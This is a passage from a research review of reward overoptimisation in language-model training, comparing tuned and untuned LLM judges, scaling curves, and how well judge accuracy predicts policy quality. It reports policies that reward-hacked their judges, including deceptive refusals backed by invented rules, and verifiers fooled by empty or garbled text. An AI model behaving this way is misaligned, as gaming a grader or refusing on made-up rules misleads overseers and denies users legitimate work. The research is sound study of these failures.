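Raychev and colleagues ran each setting once. Training again with a different random seed would produce a different policy, and tuning again would produce a different judge. For some of their other comparisons, they estimated uncertainty by resampling the recorded wins and losses, but this measures only how much the ratings depend on which comparisons took place, not how much another training run would differ.

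Coste and colleagues repeated their main PPO experiments with three seeds and found little variation. This is limited evidence here, because their models were much smaller and they used a different training method.

The 485-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is far larger than the swings between neighbouring snapshots and the tuned answer-only judge led throughout. The 261-point gap between the reasoning judges' peaks is probably real too, but this is less certain. The comparison covers only one judge size, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be at other sizes.

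### Other direct comparisons

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on general instructions. When they trained policies with GRPO on an untuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold model, improved only slightly, while the judge's own scores soon rose much higher. They also trained policies on a judge of the same size that had been tuned on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, and these policies received very high gold scores. Tuning clearly helped by this measure, but the policies earned those scores with deceptive outputs, such as refusals backed by invented rules. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on an untuned answer-only judge.

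The opposite result comes from mathematics, where the correct answers are known. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which decide whether a policy's answer matches the reference answer. A program with hand-written rules checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. The program almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it often rejected correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours.

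The second look came from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, used either as released or after fine-tuning on labelled examples of correct and incorrect answers. On a fixed test of answers that the program had rejected, tuning raised the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 on average across four datasets, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

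They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Its best average was 55.0 with the program alone, 57.3 with the untuned model added and 55.6 with the tuned model added. The run with the tuned model later collapsed because the policy learned to earn reward without answering correctly (reward hacking). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, reports that the tuned model's rewards diverged from the true ones near step 450. Huang and colleagues detected the divergence by having GPT-4o mark the same answers. GPT-4o had proved highly reliable in a separate check against human judgments.

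Tuning made the verifier accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, which may have contributed to the collapse by giving the policy more mistakes to exploit. The averages don't show this. On the dataset used to train the policy, tuning raised recall from 0.50 to 0.58, while precision barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. For every 100 correct answers that the program had wrongly rejected, the untuned model would accept 50, along with about 21 incorrect answers. The tuned model would accept 58, along with about 26 incorrect answers. However, this calculation uses answers from a different model and doesn't show which wrong answers the policy would discover.

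Tuning may not be the only cause of the reward hacking. The two runs also differed in their prompts, because only the tuned verifier's included the original question. Huang and colleagues also found that simple tricks, such as empty characters or garbled text, easily fooled all the verifiers that write out reasoning, tuned or not. A policy trained on a verifier that gives its verdict directly showed no reward hacking, even though that verifier was also fine-tuned.

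A mathematics benchmark is in one respect a better test than gold Elo, because a policy cannot raise its score by appealing to a judge's taste. But a verifier can compare answers with a reference, which a judge of stories lacks, so the mathematics result shows that tuning can backfire but not how often it does on tasks with no correct answer.

One reason for the lack of direct comparisons is the amount of training they require. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduces a new way to tune judges, describes training a separate policy on each judge as the strongest test of its method, but does not do this because it would take several full training runs. Instead, each judge picked a winner from eight responses to the same prompt in a knockout tournament, and the researchers compared the winners. In creative writing, the responses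 chosen by the new method's judge had a win rate 7.6 percentage points higher than those chosen by a judge tuned with a variant of GRPO. This tournament is a form of best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged, so it cannot reveal the kind of decline that began after step 320 in the story experiment.

### The curve behind these experiments

These experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues, who wanted to know how the gold score changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Their measure of distance was $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They set the initial policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores so that one unit equals one standard deviation. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

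$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the training method. This $\beta$ is not the one that sets the strength of the KL penalty or appears in DPO. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster at the start, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner.

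In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For illustration, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. That is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. At n = 60,000 the gold score would fall to 1.16, even though the proxy score would still be rising. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ to 0.16, the peak would rise to 1.56 and occur at an n of about 47,000.

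For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100, and returns to the initial policy's level at about 148. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.2 and doubles the divergence there to 41. Because the peak's location depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a modest improvement in a reward model can let the policy move much further from its starting point before the gold score begins to fall.

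Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results up to n = 60,000 well. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and on a single prompt the gold score can fall and then rise again. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, at 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top response by proxy score was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's.

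Random noise in the proxy would not be enough to produce such a curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a real gain in gold. The gold score rises more slowly than expected but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track gold. For example, a model that learned to reward longer answers might give high scores to answers that are far too long.

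### How labels and model size move the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the number of gold labels from very few to 90,000, which shows how much each increase helped. They did not compare tuned with untuned reward models as the story experiment did. Their scalar models began with a newly added output layer, so their scores were meaningless before training.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every choice a probability of 50%. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss to 0.684 but didn't change the gold score after best-of-n. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially higher gold score. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more labels improved reward models of every size,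 and larger models generally improved faster.

This threshold probably does not apply to judges built from today's chat models. In the story experiment, the untuned reasoning judge already agreed with gold on 60% of pairs, so tuning could improve on existing agreement. That initial agreement is also why an untuned judge can improve a policy, as both untuned judges did in that experiment.

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 90,000 comparisons. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same at every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. With a larger reward model, the policy's gold score started to decline later and so reached a higher peak, though it did not rise faster at first.

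They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to best-of-n, regardless of how each had reached that loss. Their results supported this only weakly.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models and reproduced the rise and fall. Their proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences. Larger reward models and more data again improved the final policy, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

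They also softened the decline without more labels. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores cautiously. Suppose four copies score a response at about 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 5. The average is about 2.6, so training a policy on the average would favor this response over one that all five copies score at 2.2. Using the lowest score instead gives about 2 and reverses the preference. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the copies has a similar effect.

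Both cautious methods eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n. Compared with the average for a single reward model, they raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, they reduced the decline in gold score, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping the decline took a penalty of 0.2, which also limited the policy's improvement.

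Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, although they warned that this result might depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues later tried penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 on a policy trained with their 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, and none prevented the decline. A strong enough penalty can keep a policy from reaching the region where the reward model fails, but the strength needed evidently varies between set-ups.

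The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Nobody has established whether the formula holds for generative judges under online DPO. Raychev and colleagues made early fits to the KL measurements from their runs, but they don't count these as evidence because they had smoothed some of the measurements and could not fully reconstruct how they had processed others. Gold scores for the policies that Liu and colleagues trained on 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges did not follow the expected shape. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply, and had not declined by the end of training. Gao and colleagues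 had warned that their formulas might fail once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, and in this case the manipulation also raised the gold scores.

### Judge size

The experiments on size use only tuned judges, so they show which of these produce better policies but not how the advantage over an untuned judge changes with size.

Raychev and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on judges ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With answer-only judges, larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. In the fit covering all configurations, the policy peaked at 1,488 with the 4B judge, 1,549 with the 8B judge and 1,719 with the 14B judge. The 231-point gap between the 4B and 14B results corresponds to a 79% win rate for the policy trained with the 14B judge. With reasoning judges the pattern was less regular,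 and the policy peaked slightly higher with the 8B judge (1,507) than with the 14B judge (1,451).

They summarised the results with a linear fit on the logarithms of the model sizes, using the average of each run's five best snapshots. Doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the size of a reasoning judge with a gain of 116. The fit explains 95% of the variation, but this is not surprising with six coefficients and only sixteen runs. The gains between individual sizes are also uneven. Moving from a 4B to an 8B answer-only judge raised the five-snapshot average by 46 points, while moving from 8B to 14B, which is less than a doubling, raised it by 117.

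*Checking the Checkers*, the review of verifiers, summarises an experiment by Plesner that showed a similar advantage for larger verifiers. The policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The run with the smaller verifier levelled off instead of collapsing.

Using a larger judge did not prevent the decline in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who trained three policies on tuned answer-only judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies trained on larger judges generally peaked higher and declined later, which is the pattern that a smaller $\beta$ would produce. But every policy ended with low gold scores, while most received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that had trained them. With reasoning judges, policies trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter judge declined, but those trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter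 judges did not.

The answer-only judges look much safer in the story experiments, where policies lost little after their peaks. Those runs were shorter, at about 460 steps compared with up to 1,200, so some may have ended before the policy began to decline. Step counts are only a rough guide, though, because the tasks and training methods also differed.

### Policy size

A larger policy is better able to improve and perhaps also to exploit the judge. Using a tuned 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached higher ratings throughout the range of sizes they tested. The 0.6B policy peaked at 1,013, the 4B policy at 1,488 and the 8B policy at 1,736. These ratings don't show how much each policy improved, because a larger policy usually writes better stories even before training.

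With a tuned reasoning judge of the same size, the largest policy again had the highest peak but reached it much sooner. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still at or near their best when the runs ended. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses faster, but the ratings alone are not enough to confirm that this is the cause.

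Gao and colleagues did not see this. Their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than their 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. The two findings are compatible if a larger policy reaches the same KL divergence in fewer steps, but their larger policy had a lower KL divergence after the same number of steps. The difference may instead come from the models or the training method. Gao and colleagues also compared only two policy sizes.

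The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy paired with a 4B judge averaged 1,645 over its five best snapshots, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy paired with an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy scored higher, at 1,488 compared with 1,402 for the 8B policy.

### The DPO penalty

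DPO's $\beta$ controls how strongly training ties the policy to its reference model. Raychev and colleagues tried five values with a tuned answer-only judge, and the smallest gave the best result. Among the snapshots with KL measurements, the peak gold rating was 357 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,122 with $\beta = 0.002$, which implies a win rate of almost 99% for the policy trained with the smaller value. The trend was not perfectly consistent, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

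The choice of $\beta$ matters so much because it controls how quickly DPO's updates weaken as the policy learns a preference. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of the preferred story 20 points above that of the other story. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied probability that the preferred story wins is 88%, and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to about a quarter of its initial value. With $\beta = 0.002$, the same gap implies a probability of only 51%, and the weight has hardly changed, so training keeps moving the policy for much longer. The recorded KL divergence at the peak was 0.06 with the larger $\beta$ and 0.89 with the smaller one, though smoothing makes both figures approximate.

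A low rating at $\beta = 0.1$ may thus mean only that the policy had not moved far enough from its starting point to benefit from the judge. The complete run ended at step 260 with a rating of about 378, higher than at any snapshot with a KL measurement. The tests were also too short to rule out a later decline at the smallest $\beta$, where the policy was moving fastest.

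## Among gold-tuned reward models, does the one that agrees most with gold train the best policy?

The reward model that agrees most with gold does not reliably train the best policy. In the story-writing experiments, reasoning judges agreed with gold more often than answer-only judges of the same size, but policies trained on the answer-only judges usually got higher gold ratings. In the experiments on general instructions, the policies that gold rated highest were trained on reasoning judges, but agreement doesn't explain their success, because one of the judges that failed agreed with gold more closely than any that succeeded.

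### Answer-only and reasoning judges on stories

Raychev and colleagues compared the two types of judge in eight settings, each combining one policy size with one judge size. They trained one policy with each type of judge in every setting, then used a single fit to rate all sixteen runs on the same gold Elo scale. The table shows the rating of the policy trained with the answer-only judge minus that of the policy trained with the reasoning judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

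| Policy | Judge | Difference at peak | Difference over five best snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
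| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |

The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead was 126 points, which implies a win rate of about 67%. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked at 1,048 with the 4B reasoning judge and 1,013 with the 4B answer-only judge. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven-to-one result, with a mean lead of 107.

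Five of the eight peak intervals lie entirely above zero. Raychev and colleagues resampled the recorded wins and losses 200 times, refitting the ratings and picking each run's peak again each time. The intervals therefore allow for some luck in choosing the peak, but they are probably still too narrow, because they treat all comparisons as independent even though many share a prompt or a story.

Seven out of eight is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the two types of judge were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven settings about 7% of the time. Four of the settings use 4B judges, presumably the same pair each time, so an unusually good or bad 4B judge would affect half the results.

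After the peaks, policies trained on reasoning judges fell by 130 points on average and the others fell by 60, so the others' lead grew. By the end, the average gap was close to 200 points, which gives the leading policies a win rate of about 76%.

Tuning seems to have produced this ranking, since among untuned judges the reasoning judge's policy had the higher peak. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so the difference may not come from reasoning itself. The reasoning judges were also less accurate than they could have been, because to save computation they wrote only one completion for each ordering of a pair instead of taking a majority vote.

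### Which checkpoint of a judge to use

Raychev and colleagues also compared several checkpoints from a single 4B reasoning judge's GRPO training by using each one to train a separate policy.

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gold | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300, even though the later judge's agreement with gold on the test pairs was 3.1 points higher. But this is only one pair of runs, and the earlier judge would come out ahead half the time even if the two were equally good training signals. With 1,000 test pairs, the gap in agreement could also be partly chance. The result is better evidence that the last 50 steps brought no clear benefit than that they did harm.

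These policy runs were also short, using 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000, or about 208 steps at 192 prompts a step. In the main comparison of tuned and untuned judges, the policy trained on the tuned 4B reasoning judge started to decline only after step 320, so the checkpoint test ended too early to show which version of the judge could train a policy longest before it declined.

A developer should still save several checkpoints and not assume the one with the highest agreement is the best. Agreement helps rule out weak judges, since a tuned judge at about 83% gave a much higher peak than an untuned one at 60%. To choose between judges a few points apart, the developer can train a short policy run on each and compare the results using gold. This takes one run per candidate, and the winner's rating will be slightly too high because it was the best of several. Comparing the chosen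 policy again on new prompts would correct for that.

### The opposite winner on general instructions

Liu and colleagues trained three instruction-following policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 Tulu 3 prompts that they had not used to tune the judges. They ran GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and, by default, no KL penalty. At intervals, both gold and the judge used in training scored each policy's answers to the 1,000 test prompts. The researchers instructed every judge to give very low marks to responses crafted to win a high score, because policies had produced such responses in preliminary trials.

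The table shows each judge's agreement with gold (alpha × 100) alongside the policy outcomes. The policies that reached high gold scores did so with deceptive refusals.

| Judge | How it was tuned | Agreement | Policies under gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B answer-only | Gold's scores | 87.82 | Decline |
| 14B answer-only | Gold's scores, with rubrics | 89.72 | Decline |
| 4B reasoning | GRPO alone | 85.10 | Never reach high scores |
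| 8B reasoning | GRPO alone | 85.99 | Never reach high scores |
| 4B reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 85.94 | High and still rising |
| 8B reasoning | Distillation, then GRPO | 89.34 | High and still rising |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table, the 14B judge with rubrics, trained policies that failed. The distilled 4B judge's agreement was almost four points lower, but its policies succeeded when scored by gold. The 8B judge trained by GRPO alone had nearly the same agreement as the distilled 4B judge, yet its policies scored high only with the judge that trained them. Any agreement threshold low enough to include the distilled 4B judge would also include several judges whose policies failed.

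Some of these differences in alpha may not affect the policy, because GRPO doesn't depend on how strict a judge is, as long as it is consistent. But a developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have chosen the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge must learn from gold's reasoning as well as its scores. At each size, the two kinds of reasoning judge shared a base model and were trained to match the same gold scores, but only the distilled judges had first learned to reproduce gold's reasoning. The distilled judges also had more training in total, with two or three passes through the data before GRPO, and this may have contributed to the difference.

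Rubrics were a way to pass on some of gold's reasoning with less compute. The 14B answer-only judge received them both during its own tuning and during policy training, but the policies still declined. Gold generated the rubrics from the instruction alone, so they list what a good response should contain but can't include reasoning about the specific response being judged.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues distilled separate 8B judges from gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They kept only the low- and medium-effort examples whose decisions matched gold's at high effort.

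| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement | Policies under gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 | Most severe decline |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 | Better, especially from Qwen2.5-7B |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 | Best on average |

In this comparison, agreement and policy quality rose together. However, the low-effort judge was trained on 125,000 examples, while the others each had about 165,000. Its examples were probably also easier, because the filter removed those on which brief reasoning had led gold to a different decision.

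Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 8B judges that chose between two responses instead of scoring each one. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response was the share of the other seven that it beat, so a response that won five comparisons received 0.71. Again, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did very well under gold, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge exploited its judge. Training took about six times as long as training with scores, so they ran this experiment with only one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B.

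### How far do the two studies conflict?

The two studies have opposite winners, but two features of their design could explain much of the difference. Neither study tested either explanation directly.

One possible explanation is how the reasoning judges were trained. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs by GRPO alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. The only reasoning judges that did well in either study had learned from gold's reasoning, and the story experiments couldn't include such a judge because gold wrote no reasoning. This would explain why the reasoning judges lost on stories, but not why the answer-only judges did so well there when every answer-only judge failed on general instructions.

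The other is the resemblance between the winning judge and gold. Answer-only judges won with the story gold, which gives its verdict immediately, and reasoning judges won with gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it scores. A judge that works as gold does may share gold's errors, and a policy that learns to exploit those errors will then score well with gold too. If so, some of the winner's advantage comes from its similarity to gold rather than from a better policy. The experiment on reasoning effort is consistent with this explanation, because policies did worse as the judge's reasoning became shorter than gold's usual reasoning.

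Writing out reasoning can't be enough, though, since the judges trained by GRPO alone also wrote out their reasoning and failed. The resemblance would have to extend to what the reasoning contains. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that their gold and their answer-only judges may share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models. They had a different judge compare some of the finished stories, but the result was inconclusive.

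The studies differ in other ways that could matter.

| | Stories | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | Online DPO | GRPO |
| Judge's output | The better of two stories | Usually a score from 0 to 9 |
| Duration | About 460 steps | Up to 1,200 steps |
| Responses per step | 384 | At least 1,024 |
| Tie to the starting model | DPO with β = 0.02 | None by default |
| Gold's model family | Same as the judges' | Different from the judges' |

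The scoring method is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues got the same winner with pairwise judges. The length of the runs is a more likely explanation, because the story runs may have stopped before a decline began. A full story run produced about 177,000 responses, while the longest runs on general instructions produced at least 1.2 million. Policies trained on the distilled judges improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of their gains.

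### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Agreement measures only whether a reward model's verdicts match the gold labels, not whether its reasoning is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how often models reach correct verdicts through flawed reasoning. In mathematics, this almost never happened, because a problem has so many possible answers that faulty reasoning rarely produces the right one. When models chose between two responses, they often picked the right one but gave a flawed critique. Wrong choices nearly always came with flawed critiques.

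Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this observation into a measure called rationale consistency. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection of preference labels for which human experts had also explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and discarded general remarks. The judge under test lists its own reasons, and another model matches them to the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a single vague remark cannot count several times. If $S_k$ is the total matching score on example $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of human points, then over $N$ examples

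$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}.$$

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert rejected one response for four reasons, including that it omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 counted the characters and noticed the missing name, and its reasons matched three of the expert's four. None of o3-mini's reasons, which included the appeal of an emoji, matched the expert's. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

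Even the best of the 19 models tested scored about 0.4. A low score does not prove that a judge reasons badly, since it may have good reasons that the expert didn't mention. But the scores depend little on which model does the matching. Two very different matchers gave almost identical results ($R^2 = 0.983$).

Wang and colleagues then trained judges to give better reasons. Their baseline used GRPO with a reward for the verdict alone, as in the story experiments. Their own method multiplied that reward by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons,

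$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k,$$

where $H$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match. The precisions at those places are 1, 1 and 0.75, so a correct verdict earns 2.75/4, or 0.69. If the matches came third, fourth and fifth, it would earn only 0.36, so the formula favours judges that put the important reasons first. A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing, whereas *EnGRICH*, the method for rewarding good critiques, always gives some reward for a correct verdict. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judges then gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasons.

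Both judges earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts during training, but the reasons they gave diverged. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with verdict-only training and rose to 0.37 with the combined reward. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training, but was close to zero with the combined reward.

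Wang and colleagues tested each judge as a training signal by using it to train a 30-billion-parameter policy for 90 steps of GRPO. They evaluated the resulting policies on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which another model compares a policy's answers with a baseline's.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a judge | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Trained on the verdict-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
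| Trained on the judge with the combined reward | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, but the two-point gain on hard prompts is not. The policy trained with the combined-reward judge may have improved because it received more correct verdicts, rather than as a direct result of better reasons. That judge was also more accurate on unfamiliar tests, scoring 82.0% compared with 75.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

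The runs were also only ninety steps long, too short to show whether a judge with better reasons would resist the deceptive strategy that Liu and colleagues observed. Policies in their experiments took hundreds of steps to discover that strategy, which also fooled the grader on Arena-Hard v2.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

The same judge can produce different policies depending on how training uses its verdicts. GRPO needs a number for each response, but a pairwise judge gives only a preference between two responses. A common solution, which *GRAM* also uses, is to reward each response with the probability that it beats a reference response. *RRC* tested whether this conversion makes poor use of the judge's ability.

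In one study, researchers tuned scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preference labels from HelpSteer3, though the generative models also learned from experts' explanations. The generative models were clearly better at choosing between responses in static tests, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used their probabilities as rewards to train a policy.

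One problem is that a judge is nearly certain of its verdict after reasoning its way to it. Suppose four responses all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the last response gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had lost outright and the others had won. A small, meaningless change in the judge's confidence then has the same effect as a real difference in quality.

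*RRC* uses only the verdicts. In its simplest version, the judge compares the policy's responses with one another, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. Liu and colleagues used essentially the same reward with pairwise judges. The judge can also vote eight times on each pair. When verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a further step looks for the ranking that overrules the fewest votes.

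A second version compares each response with a set of anchors, which are responses written by a fixed reference policy, so the standard of comparison stays the same as the policy improves. With eight responses and eight anchors, this takes 64 comparisons, while comparing every pair of responses takes 28. With eight anchors, this version needs fewer comparisons only when there are more than 17 responses to a prompt. If the policy improved so much that every response beat every anchor, the rewards would all be equal and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

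The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure how often a grader prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | Arena-Hard v2, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 27.4% | 6.4% |
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% | 7.4% |
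| Verdict probability, reasoning judge | 31.4% | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Verdict probability, answer-only judge | 32.4% | 35.1% | 8.0% |
| Wins against other responses | 36.4% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% | 11.0% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 37.5% | 41.3% | 11.2% |

Replacing the probability with a count of wins raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.0 points with the 3B judge and 2.9 with the 8B judge. Each judge stayed the same, so its static agreement could not have caused the gain. Switching from a scalar model to a generative one had raised the score by only 0.9 and 2.6 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, but win counts also beat probabilities in nearly every comparison on five benchmarks and with a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, so the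 results do not show whether the policies would have declined with more training.

The two verdict-probability rows also compare reasoning and answer-only judges, but with human labels as gold and a separate model as the grader. Neither type leads consistently, and no difference exceeds one point.

Poorly calibrated probabilities cannot explain the reversal on stories. Online DPO uses only which story the judge prefers, not its probabilities, and the reasoning judges still did worse. On general instructions, Liu and colleagues weighted the possible marks by the judge's probabilities. That should have put reasoning judges at a disadvantage, yet the distilled ones did better.

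## How well does static accuracy predict policy quality across reward models in general?

Static accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning much less reliably. The evidence comes from studies that each compare nine to 113 reward models, far more than the comparisons among gold-tuned judges include. Most of these reward models were not tuned on the judgement that later graded the policies, so the studies show how well accuracy predicts policy quality in general.

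Studies of this question mostly report correlations. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings match. In both, 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect reversal.

### Reward models with deliberately corrupted labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made reward models of varying quality by training ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each with a different share of its training labels reversed. They used each copy in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. If one copy had 5% of its labels reversed and another had 20%, their training labels differed on 15% of the data.

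For each pair, they measured how often the proxy ranked responses from RewardBench in the same order as gold. They then optimised one policy against the proxy and another against gold with identical settings, and compared the improvements:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If training on gold raises the score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. Wen and colleagues use this ratio to estimate regret, the loss from using a proxy, although a higher ratio means a better policy.

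The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they carry less information than 90 independent results.

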